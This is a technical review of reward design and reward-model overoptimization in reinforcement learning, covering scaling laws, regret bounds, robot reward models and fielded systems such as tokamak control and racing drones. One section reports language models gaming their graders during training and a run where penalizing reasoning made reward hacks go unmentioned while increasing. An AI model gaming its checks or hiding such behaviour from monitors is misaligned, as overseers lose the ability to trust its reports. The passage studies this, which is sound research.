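Here $V$ is the threshold and $\varepsilon$ is slightly above the average value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. The number $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. When $p$ is small, the designer has to identify many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

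With $V = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $p$ at one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which a developer could supply. Marklund and colleagues argue that real requirements are far higher, because describing a single safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes. But with $V = 0.5$, each halving of $\varepsilon$ adds only about half a bit to the bracket, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be unimaginably small for the bracket to reach terabytes. The practical conclusion therefore depends on a quantity that nobody has measured.

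The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about other blackouts. An extension lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would help little, because bringing about any outcome in a group may be no easier than bringing about a particular one. That seems doubtful for a broad group, such as all the ways of keeping the grid running, because a capable agent could usually achieve at least one of them.

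The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the reward in advance and that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for the proxy. A planner with an excellent dynamics model would come close to meeting these assumptions, whether it has a known reward or a reward model learned from human choices. The theorem covers both cases, so it is no reason to prefer learned rewards to written ones.

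Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can be useful. Under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information about the true reward is enough for an agent optimizing some proxy to do better than one acting with no information, provided a penalty keeps the agent close enough to its uninformed behavior. They leave open whether continually updating the reward would prevent catastrophe, and whether the result applies to systems that stop learning before people use them.

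## Do learned rewards survive optimization?

Learned rewards have a problem beyond the risk that Marklund and colleagues describe for almost any fixed reward. A reward model is usually accurate for behavior like that in its training data, but an agent that maximizes the model's scores moves toward behavior that scores unusually high, which may be unlike anything in the data. Some of those high scores reflect real quality and others are errors, and optimization favors both.

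When an agent plans inside a learned dynamics model, even a correct hand-written reward can fail, because the model can produce states that never occur in reality.

### Impossible images in a video game

Talvitie (2018) studied this in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, using a simple game called Shooter. A ship at the bottom of the screen moves left and right and fires at three targets near the top. Each shot costs 1 point. A hit earns 10 points, or 20 if it strikes the middle of the target, and the explosion shows which.

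The dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next image from a 7-by-5-pixel patch of the current one. For some pixels in a target, this patch doesn't include the bullet just below the target. The model therefore gets part of the explosion wrong and produces an image that the real game never shows.

Someone who knows the rules would write a reward function that checks for the game's real explosions. It would correctly score every image the game can produce but give the distorted explosion no points. Another function could give that image 20 points, or 1,000, and be just as accurate on the game's own images, so no amount of data from the game can determine the right value. For planning, the best value is 20, because the shot would hit the middle of the target in the real game.

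Talvitie turned this idea into a bound. Suppose the same actions are carried out in the real game and in the model. At step $t$, the game is in state $s_t$ and the model is in state $z_t$. The true return is the sum of the real rewards, and the planner's estimate is the sum of the rewards it assigns to the model's states. The average error in that estimate is therefore at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\lvert R(s_t,a_t) - \hat R(z_t,a_t)\rvert\,\bigr],$$

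where $R$ is the true reward and $\hat R$ is the reward function that the planner uses. Talvitie calls this the hallucinated reward error. It compares only the rewards, so the states don't have to match.

For example, suppose a shot hits the middle of a target at step 3, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and all the other rewards agree. The written function gives the distorted image a reward of 0 instead of 20, which adds $0.81 \times 20 = 16.2$ to the error. A reward model that gives the image 20 adds nothing. An older bound adds the reward error in real states to the error in the dynamics model, so it is the same whether the planner uses the written function or the reward model.

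The new bound holds when the game is deterministic and the planner chooses its simulated actions without looking at the states, for example at random. It also suggests training the reward model by running the same actions in the game and in the planner's model of the game, then labeling the images from that model with the game's rewards. MuZero trains its reward predictions similarly.

### How the written reward performed in Shooter

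Talvitie compared the written reward function with two reward models, one fitted to real images and one to the dynamics model's own images. Talvitie also trained the dynamics model in two ways, one of which taught it to correct its earlier prediction errors.

- When the dynamics model could in principle predict every pixel, the written reward worked fairly well. With the error-correcting dynamics model, however, both reward models did better.
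- When the middle of each target moved from side to side, the dynamics model could not predict its position. Both reward models again outperformed the written reward, and the one fitted to the model's images did best.
- When the patch was too small to predict the explosions, planning with the written reward failed under both kinds of dynamics training. With the error-correcting dynamics model and a reward model fitted to its images, the planner did about as well as with perfect dynamics.

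The argument that a known reward adds no error assumed accurate dynamics, and these results weaken it. The results are less encouraging for tasks whose reward nobody can compute, because the reward models learned from correct scores that the game supplied. The training method also had to restart the game from chosen states, which is often impossible with a physical machine.

The written reward in Shooter was fragile partly because it depended on exact pixel patterns. If a cost depends smoothly on the distance to a target, as PILCO's does, a small error in the predicted state causes only a small error in the cost. So the problem is probably less severe in many control tasks than in Shooter.

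### How overoptimization happens

Even with a perfect model of the environment's dynamics, the reward model still has errors. Overoptimization is the decline in true performance when an agent optimizes its policy too hard against a proxy reward.

Some errors in a learned reward don't make the true reward fall as the proxy score is optimized. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that is wrong by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly. With independent random errors, high-scoring answers tend to be worse than their scores suggest, but the true reward doesn't necessarily fall as the score rises. Suppose the true rewards and the errors both follow bell curves around zero with equal variance. An answer with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected true reward of 2, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected true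 reward of 3, so choosing the higher score is still right.

A decline occurs only if the reward model's errors grow in the direction the policy moves. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, so a policy could raise its score by apologizing more without giving better answers. Pan and colleagues describe a more general cause of such errors: training a language model to output a single score can distort what it learned earlier and make it less reliable on unfamiliar text.

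### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

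"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$, a simpler method that generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the starting policy, which is the average of the log ratio that the RLHF penalty uses. For best-of-$n$, this divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000.

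If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

Both $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the optimization method. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold score under best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = a/(2b) = 2.5$, with a gain of 1.25. This corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gain falls to zero at $d = 5$, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting policy, although it needs a larger KL divergence to achieve the same improvement.

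The best-of-$n$ formula, found using values of $n$ up to 1,000, correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one and peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of formula fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

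### Low average error and high regret

Developers usually test a reward model by its average error on held-out data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) shows that a low average error does not guarantee low regret, meaning the true return lost by optimizing the learned reward instead of the true one.

Suppose a language model has 10,000 equally likely answers to a question. The reward model correctly scores 9,999 of them at 10 points each, but it gives the last one 20 points when it is worth 0. The average error is only 0.002 points. A policy that maximizes the score always gives the worthless answer, losing the 10 points that any other answer is worth.

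If the average error is $\varepsilon$ and a behavior makes up a share $p$ of the data, the error on that behavior can be as large as $\varepsilon/p$. An extremely small average error would therefore rule out large mistakes on everything the data cover. But most possible essays or robot movements never appear in any dataset, so $p$ is zero for them and the average error doesn't limit how wrong their scores can be.

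### How much optimization the data can support

More comparisons should make a reward model safer to optimize. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much safer. In their simplified theory, each answer has an independent true reward, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $M$ comparisons, a policy's average gain can be at most

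$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows and $p$ is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so more optimization could help while $K$ is smaller. Once the logarithm is smaller, further optimization cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing $K$ with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Because the logarithm grows slowly, raising $pM$ from a thousand to a million increases the largest possible gain by only about 38%.

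They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward, much smaller proxy models, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that best-of-$n$ reached grew almost exactly with the square root of $\ln M$, although $\ln M$ itself fit about as well for the smallest proxy. They have not yet tested the rule with human judgments or full reinforcement learning.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern on more practical tasks when it trained language models on rewards from written rubrics. On a separate medical benchmark, the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On a science benchmark, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

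In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained for legal reasoning lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 held-out examples. It failed 141 examples that it had previously answered correctly and improved on only 4. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, which a reader could easily have mistaken for progress.

### What robot reward models get right

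In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether robot reward models are ready to be optimized against. They compared 27 evaluators on RRM-Bench-1K, their benchmark of 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Annotators marked each time a robot completed or undid part of a task, so the correct score can fall as well as rise.

The final scores were useful. The best evaluators picked the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for random choice. The top tenth of videos in Robometer's ranking contained about twice the usual share of complete successes.

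The scores given during an attempt were much less reliable. The table compares several evaluators with a control that ignores the video and reports only the elapsed time. The first two columns are correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Evaluator | Agreement with elapsed time | Agreement with final completion | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
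| Elapsed time only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% | – |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward (4B) | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the video's frames in order | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |

The first column covers successful attempts, where progress and time usually rise together. Researchers often use this measure to judge reward models, but a model that reported only elapsed time would get a perfect score. In the other columns, even the strongest evaluators missed most setbacks. In attempts that failed or included setbacks, nearly two thirds of the evaluators usually tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. In one video, a robot knocked over the bookshelf it was supposed to fill, and two of the nine evaluators shown gave it a higher score at the end than before the fall.

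Hiding the important part of the scene made nearly every evaluator less accurate, and none could report that it lacked the evidence to judge.

Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that a reward model must be more accurate when it is optimized harder. Choosing among six imagined futures, as in the experiment with Robometer and DreamZero, requires only a good ranking of those six. Training a policy on a score given at every moment is riskier, because the policy can learn to seek out situations where the score rises without real progress.

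### When success and failure rise together

The classic sign of overoptimization is a falling true score. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that serious reward errors can remain hidden while the true score rises. They fine-tuned a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Sometimes the robot opened the upper drawer instead, and Robometer scored this almost as highly as success.

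The researchers also tested a corrected version of the reward. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its original position, rendered the images again, and had Robometer score them. With this correction, opening the wrong drawer earned little reward.

| Policy | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
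|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Trained on RoboReward | 23% | 26% | not tested | not tested |
| Trained on the simulator's completion signal | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Trained on the corrected Robometer reward | 31% | 16% | 18% | 11% |

In simulation, training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the increase in failures.

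The reward model also looked accurate beforehand, scoring a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures achieved very little, which made them easy to recognize. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the success scored higher only 54% of the time.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which weights each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$, explains what happened. Before training, successes had an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt received its group's average score and $\beta$ were 0.5, success would rise from 17% to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to about 23%, while the other failures would become less common. Wrong-drawer failures can therefore increase even when the reward model scores them below successes, as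 long as it scores them above the average attempt.

The effect was even larger in a task where the robot had to stack a red cube that sat next to a similar decoy. In one arrangement, training on Robometer raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. The corrected reward removed these mistakes and raised success from 19% to 82%. This correction is promising, but it needs a simulator during training to move the objects back.

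### Written checks under the same pressure

The simulator's completion signal is a programmed check. It worked clearly better than Robometer with the same starting policy, optimizer and amount of training. It read each drawer's position directly, so the robot could not earn credit by opening the wrong one. This is good evidence that a correct check withstands optimization better than a learned judge, but on a real robot such a check needs sensors that measure the right thing.

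A capable agent can also exploit gaps in a check. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. *Why do models task game* studied several recent language models and found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's abilities, and whether partial success would earn points.

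Penalties can also go wrong under optimization. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyzes a small training run in which a penalty mistakenly affected the model's written reasoning. During the run, words related to reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. But features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

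In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, such mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The run that penalized the reasoning was not part of any production model, but it shows that penalizing what a model writes about its behavior can remove the evidence of a problem while the problem grows.

Designers can at least read and correct a faulty check. More training data may correct a known mistake in a reward model, but the retrained model can make new mistakes elsewhere.

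### Staying close to known behavior

The most common remedy is the KL penalty that RLHF already uses. In the example with 10,000 answers, the best policy under a penalty with $\beta = 1$ still gives the worthless answer 69% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, this falls to 1.5%. The right strength depends on the size of the reward model's worst errors, which developers usually don't know.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures kept increasing with KL divergence, so gentler optimization only slowed their growth.

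A small KL divergence isn't always safe either. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on a held-out test fell from 50% at training step 15 to 33% at step 45, even though the recorded KL divergence was still about 0.007. A small average change can therefore include a harmful change in the part of an answer that matters.

Very tight limits on KL divergence also prevent useful learning. Under the bound from Aouad and colleagues, a divergence of 0.02 allows an average gain of at most $0.2\sigma$, while a divergence of 2 allows up to $2\sigma$ with enough data.

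### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust scores they disagree on. Suppose three models all give ordinary answers 10 points, but give a worthless answer 8, 20 and 32. An agent that uses the average score prefers the worthless answer, which averages 20. If it uses the lowest of the three scores instead, it prefers the ordinary answers.

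Theory gives some support to this kind of caution. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds. The proof requires the data to cover good behavior well enough, since caution doesn't help estimate the value of behavior that is missing from the data.

Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. If all three models had given the worthless answer about 20 points, taking the lowest score would not have helped. The drawer experiments suggest such shared mistakes happen in practice. Robometer and RoboReward come from different research teams, but both scored wrong-drawer failures far above the average attempt, and training on either increased those failures by about 11 points. Combining the two would probably not have solved the problem. An earlier study of language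 models, which Aouad and colleagues also cite, similarly concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

### Fresh labels during training

Developers can also keep collecting judgments as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did with short clips. Gao and colleagues found that using four times as many comparisons to train a reward model substantially improved the final gold score, while training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it.

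Repeated labeling also has limits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Wolf and colleagues slowed overoptimization by retraining the reward model on updated feedback, but each round helped less than the one before. The logarithmic rule from Aouad and colleagues might also suggest diminishing returns, but it assumes that developers choose all the comparisons in advance, so labels that target the policy's latest mistakes could help more than the rule predicts.

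A small number of labels can also reveal a problem before training starts. Luo and colleagues propose running the starting policy, labeling each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scoring all the attempts with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they would replace, training should make those failures more common. This test was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training.

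The test needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run, so a person could label them by watching videos. But someone has to know which failures to look for. A policy may also discover behavior during training that never appeared in those first attempts, and the test doesn't show how the reward model will score it.

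## What working systems use as their reward

Developers' accounts give mixed evidence on whether the lack of a reward formula has kept reinforcement learning out of real use. If it had, the successes should come only from tasks with an obvious formula. For plasma control, racing drones and walking robots, engineers wrote the formula and usually computed it in a simulator, where every quantity is available. A leading system that learns on real robot arms uses a fitted reward instead.

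### Plasma control in tokamaks

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to control all 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. They trained it in a physics simulator with a model-free algorithm, then ran it on the machine without further training.

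Designers wrote the reward as a set of targets for quantities such as the plasma's current, position and shape. At each step, a program measures how far each quantity is from its target, converts the difference into a score between 0 and 1, and combines the scores into one number. The conversion is smooth, so the algorithm still gets a useful signal when the errors are large.

How the scores are combined also matters. Suppose the score is 0.9 for the current and 0.1 for the shape. Their ordinary average is 0.5, and raising either score by 0.1 adds 0.05. Their geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$. Raising the shape's score to 0.2 increases this to 0.42, while raising the current's score to 1 increases it only to 0.32. With a geometric mean, which the designers used as one option, the algorithm therefore gains most by raising the lowest score.

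Degrave and colleagues report making only minor adjustments to the reward for each new plasma shape. In a test of basic control, the shape error was 0.75 centimeters, within the goal of 2 centimeters. Some parts of the reward dealt with flaws in the equipment or the simulator. For example, the power supplies could get stuck when a coil's current changed direction, so the designers used the reward to discourage currents near zero.

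A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), lists reward design, persistent tracking errors and long training times among the drawbacks that had limited the method's use. It was hard to find a reward that an algorithm could learn from and that also produced accurate control. This is direct evidence that reward design can hold back a real application even when the engineers know what they want and can write a formula for it. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) uses a similar reward for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The reward equals 1 when the plasma has the target shape and falls toward 0 as the plasma moves away from that shape.

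A more recent project on DIII-D is closer to PILCO. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, wanted to control how fast the plasma rotates at each distance from its center. Accurate simulators of this rotation are lacking, so they trained 25 neural network dynamics models on about 18,000 past experiments. They then used PPO to train a policy inside these models, picking one model at random for each simulated experiment.

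Their reward is the negative squared difference between the actual and target rotation, summed over 33 points. It has no weights to tune. The average of a squared error can also be computed exactly, as PILCO requires, although this method only needs to evaluate the error at predicted states.

On the real machine, the policy responded sensibly when the target changed, but the rotation stayed consistently off target. The policy tracked the target noticeably better in simulation, and Sonker and colleagues attribute much of the difference to measurement. The training data contained smooth rotation profiles that a program had reconstructed after each experiment, while on the machine the policy had to rely on noisier real-time estimates. The real test was brief, but it suggests that the reward was one of the easier parts of the project.

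### Racing drones

In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a race for autonomous drones in Abu Dhabi, then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe training the drone's controller with PPO in a simulator. The goal of the race was to complete two laps in the shortest time, but the training reward had eight weights and two thresholds.

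The team tried several reward functions during the competition. The six networks it used had the same crash penalty but different values for other reward weights. The most reliable network succeeded on 88% of its 43 flights, with a best time of about 23 seconds, while the fastest finished in 16.56 seconds. The networks also differed in how much the simulator varied the drone's physics during training, so these results don't isolate the effect of the reward.

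One reward term penalized the drone for not keeping the gates in view. During training, the control network received the drone's exact position, so it could fly without seeing the gates. In the real race, however, a separate vision program had to estimate the position from its view of the gates. Bahnam and colleagues note that separating vision from control in this way increases the need for reward shaping.

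Several of the same researchers later removed that separation. Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025), in *SkyDreamer*, trained a single policy that turns outlines of the gates and a few motion measurements into motor commands. Its reward at each step is

$$r = 5\,r_{\text{progress}} - r_{\text{rotation}} + 30\,r_{\text{gate}}.$$

The progress term is how many meters closer the drone got to the next gate. Flying 2 meters away and back earns −10 and then +10, so the detour adds nothing to the total. The rotation term penalizes very fast turning, which blurs the camera image and can overwhelm the motion sensor. The gate term is 1 at the center of a gate and falls to 0 at its edge.

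The formula has no term for lap time. Discounting provides one incentive to fly fast. At 90 steps per second and $\gamma = 0.997$, a reward that arrives one second later is worth about 24% less. A faster drone also passes more gates in the same time.

After a change to the system, the policy learned to look at the gates without a reward term for doing so. The researchers also left out a collision penalty, because it slowed learning and the drone already lost all future rewards when it crashed. They had to add a penalty for abrupt changes in motor commands because early policies kept switching the motors between full power and off, which worked in simulation but could burn out real motors. In real flights, the finished drone reached 21 meters per second.

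SkyDreamer builds on DreamerV3, so it trains its policy on imagined flights with a fitted reward. The designers had a formula for the reward, but it requires the drone's exact position. The simulator supplied that position during training, but the real drone has no sensor that measures it directly.

### Walking robots

Rewards for walking robots often have more terms. *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025) rewards a robot for matching a target position, orientation, velocity and rotation, and discourages excessive actions. Most terms are bell curves around the target, much like PILCO's cost. The designers set the parameters separately for each motion, and some terms apply only during certain phases of a motion.

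*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) likewise combines rewards for the right speed and foot contacts with terms for posture, joint motion, effort and changes in action. Designers must choose a weight for each term, but they can reuse the same kinds of terms from one robot to the next, which probably makes the work easier than designing a reward for a new task.

### A success classifier on real robot arms

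Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, present HIL-SERL, a system that learns from camera images while controlling real robot arms. Its tasks include inserting a memory card into a computer, assembling a shelf and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. The researchers write that designing a detailed reward takes a lot of time for each task and is not feasible for some complex ones. They used a fitted success classifier instead:

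1. An operator steers the robot through the task and collects about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else. This takes around five minutes.
2. The system trains a classifier to recognize success from camera images. If the classifier makes mistakes, the operator can add examples that correct them.
3. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
4. The robot practices, earning a reward only when the classifier detects success. Tasks that involve grasping also have a small penalty for opening or closing the gripper, which discourages unnecessary movements.
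5. The operator takes over when the robot gets stuck, and does so less often as it improves.

The classifiers generally reached more than 95% accuracy on test data. That may not be enough, because a robot has many chances to trigger a false reward. If an attempt produces 100 images and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of failed attempts earn at least one reward. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure could be much lower, but false alarms are still worth correcting before training.

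The trained policies succeeded in every reported test, while policies that imitated the same amount of human data succeeded about 50% of the time on average. The trained policies were also 1.8 times faster on average. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks and 6 hours for fitting a timing belt. *ReF-HIL* (2026) still uses HIL-SERL as a baseline on five real tasks.

This is strong evidence that a robot can learn a difficult task without a handwritten formula for success. It also suggests that a fitted reward can withstand hours of optimization when the task is narrow, the scene stays similar and a person is watching. However, training still took human effort, and Luo and colleagues found the operator's corrections crucial for the harder tasks.

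### Comparing the sources of reward

Language model developers often combine several kinds of reward. DeepSeek's 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1 describes using programmed checks to score answers to tasks such as mathematics and coding, and reward models trained on preferences to score responses to more general requests. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, the developers used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

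The table uses the four conditions from the beginning: (a) a formula with an exact average, (b) a formula the algorithm can evaluate at any state, (c) sampled rewards only, and (d) no reward signal.

| System | Who supplied the reward, and in what form | What the algorithm had | What the reward measures | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV plasma shape | Designers: combined scores for several targets | (c), from code in a simulator | Simulated current, position and shape | Minor changes for each plasma shape |
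| DIII-D plasma rotation | Researchers: squared error | (b) | Rotation predicted by learned models | No weights to set |
| MonoRace | Researchers: eight weighted terms | (c), from code in a simulator | Simulated position and motion | Several versions during the competition |
| SkyDreamer | Researchers: three weighted terms | (c), with a fitted reward model | Simulated position and rotation | Collision penalty left out, smoothness penalty added |
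| Walking robots | Researchers: many weighted terms | (c) in a simulator, or (b) if the formula scores a learned model's predictions | Body motion, foot contacts and effort | Weights set by hand, sometimes for each motion |
| HIL-SERL | Operators: examples of success and failure | (d) at first, then (c) from a classifier | Camera images | About five minutes of examples, plus corrections |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Developers: programmed checks and preference data | (c) | Answers, test results and text | Short use of preference rewards |

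None of these systems needed condition (a), which PILCO requires. In most of them, an engineer had working reward code, but the learning algorithm received only the code's numerical output. Google Maps is an example of a large practical system that began without an adequate reward formula, and it learned its route rewards from recorded trips.

### When the inputs to a formula can't be measured

A reward formula is useful only if a program can obtain its inputs. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, consider a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a certain place. A camera system can estimate the cup's position $p$, so the reward for placing it could be $-\lVert p - p_{\text{target}} \rVert$. But the cup's position doesn't show whether it is clean, so "cleanliness needs its own observable criterion." A designer might use a close-up image or a chemical test, and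 the reward would then be only as reliable as that evidence. Even a grasp can be hard to confirm, since the gripper may have closed without holding the cup.

The reward's inputs have to be available wherever the learning takes place. In a simulator, a program can read the exact position of a drone or the shape of a plasma. The trained policy runs without the reward, so the real machine doesn't have to measure those quantities to calculate it. HIL-SERL learned on real hardware, so it needed a way to recognize success from the robot's cameras.

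If a planner uses a learned dynamics model, the model must predict everything the reward formula depends on. A formula that depends on dirt can't be evaluated if the model predicts only joint angles. The dynamics model in *Beyond Domain Randomization* has one part that predicts the robot's own sensor readings and another that predicts information available only during training. A reward formula can use such extra predictions even though the finished robot can't measure the same quantities.

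Ozan, Nóvoa and colleagues (2025), in *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning*, show how a known formula can become an estimated reward. They trained a controller to calm a simulated chaotic flow, using a standard test problem called the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The reward is

$$r = -\left(\frac{\lVert u \rVert}{\sqrt{n}} + \lambda \lVert a \rVert\right),$$

where $u$ lists the flow's velocity at every point, $n$ is the number of values used to describe the flow, $a$ is the control action, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for effort. The formula is short and exact, but it needs the whole flow, while the controller has only noisy readings from a limited number of sensors.

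Their method runs many copies of an approximate flow model and corrects them whenever sensor readings arrive. With a single velocity, the correction is

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{forecast} + K\,(\text{reading} - \text{forecast}), \qquad K = \frac{v_{\text{forecast}}}{v_{\text{forecast}} + v_{\text{sensor}}},$$

where each $v$ is a variance. If the forecast is 4 with a variance of 1, and the sensor reads 2 with a variance of 3, then $K$ is 0.25 and the new estimate is 3.5. With many velocities, the same method also uses the relationships between them, so a reading at one point can correct the estimate at another.

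Researchers who study partly observed systems often assume that the algorithm receives the correct reward even when it can't observe the full state. Ozan and colleagues could supply that reward because they simulated their flow. They found that using this reward destabilized training when the estimated flow differed from the true one, so they calculated the reward from the estimate as well.

Suppose the estimate shows a calm flow on two occasions, but on the second the real flow has a velocity of 2 everywhere. Ignoring effort, the true rewards are 0 and −2. The network that predicts returns gets the same input both times, so it can't predict the difference. A reward calculated from the estimate is 0 both times, so it is consistent but wrong the second time. The controller is then not rewarded for removing turbulence that the estimate misses.

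Averaging can hide errors too. If half the copies predict a velocity of 2 and half predict −2, the average is 0, so the flow appears calm even though every copy predicts motion. PILCO avoids this problem by averaging the cost over the possible states instead of taking the cost of the average state.

Ozan and colleagues calmed the flow with partial readings and approximate models, and judged the result by the true flow. But one of their two models learned from complete recordings of the flow, which are rarely available outside a simulation. The study is good evidence that knowing the formula for a reward and being able to calculate it are separate requirements.

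### Why PILCO-style methods have had limited use

PILCO learned some tasks in less than a minute of experience, but none of the systems in the table uses it. Its restrictions on the reward are one of several possible reasons.

*Using Parameterized Black-Box Priors to Scale Up Model-Based Policy Search for Robotics* (Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2017) lists the restrictions on rewards and policies among PILCO's drawbacks. PILCO is also slow. It takes about an hour of computation for 15 episodes of the cart-pole task, and extra processor cores don't help. Black-DROPS eased both problems, but model-based policy search still worked only on simple systems, whose states and actions together had at most 10 to 15 dimensions.

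The amount of data needed to learn the dynamics usually grows exponentially with the number of state and action variables. The cart-pole task has four state variables and one action, so trying ten values of each gives 100,000 combinations. With 15 variables there are $10^{15}$. A Gaussian process doesn't need to see every combination, but its predictions become less reliable as the data become sparser. The standard calculation also takes about eight times as long when the amount of data doubles.

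Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret overcame the limit for one robot by adding knowledge of its dynamics. Their six-legged robot had 48 state variables and 18 actions. They used a simulator as the starting point for the Gaussian process, so the predicted change in the state became

$$M(x) + k_*^\top K^{-1}(y - m).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the simulator's prediction for the new input, $y$ lists the changes recorded on the real robot, and $m$ lists the simulator's predictions of those changes. $K$ and $k_*$ are defined as in PILCO. The second term corrects the simulator's prediction near real data, and the model relies on the simulator elsewhere.

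The algorithm can also adjust the simulator's settings, such as the length of a leg, to fit the data. With this method, the robot learned new ways of walking after 16 to 30 seconds of experience. Allowing any reward function had not been enough to make learning work on robots of this size, but better prior knowledge of the dynamics was enough. This is fairly strong evidence that the dynamics were the main obstacle in this case.

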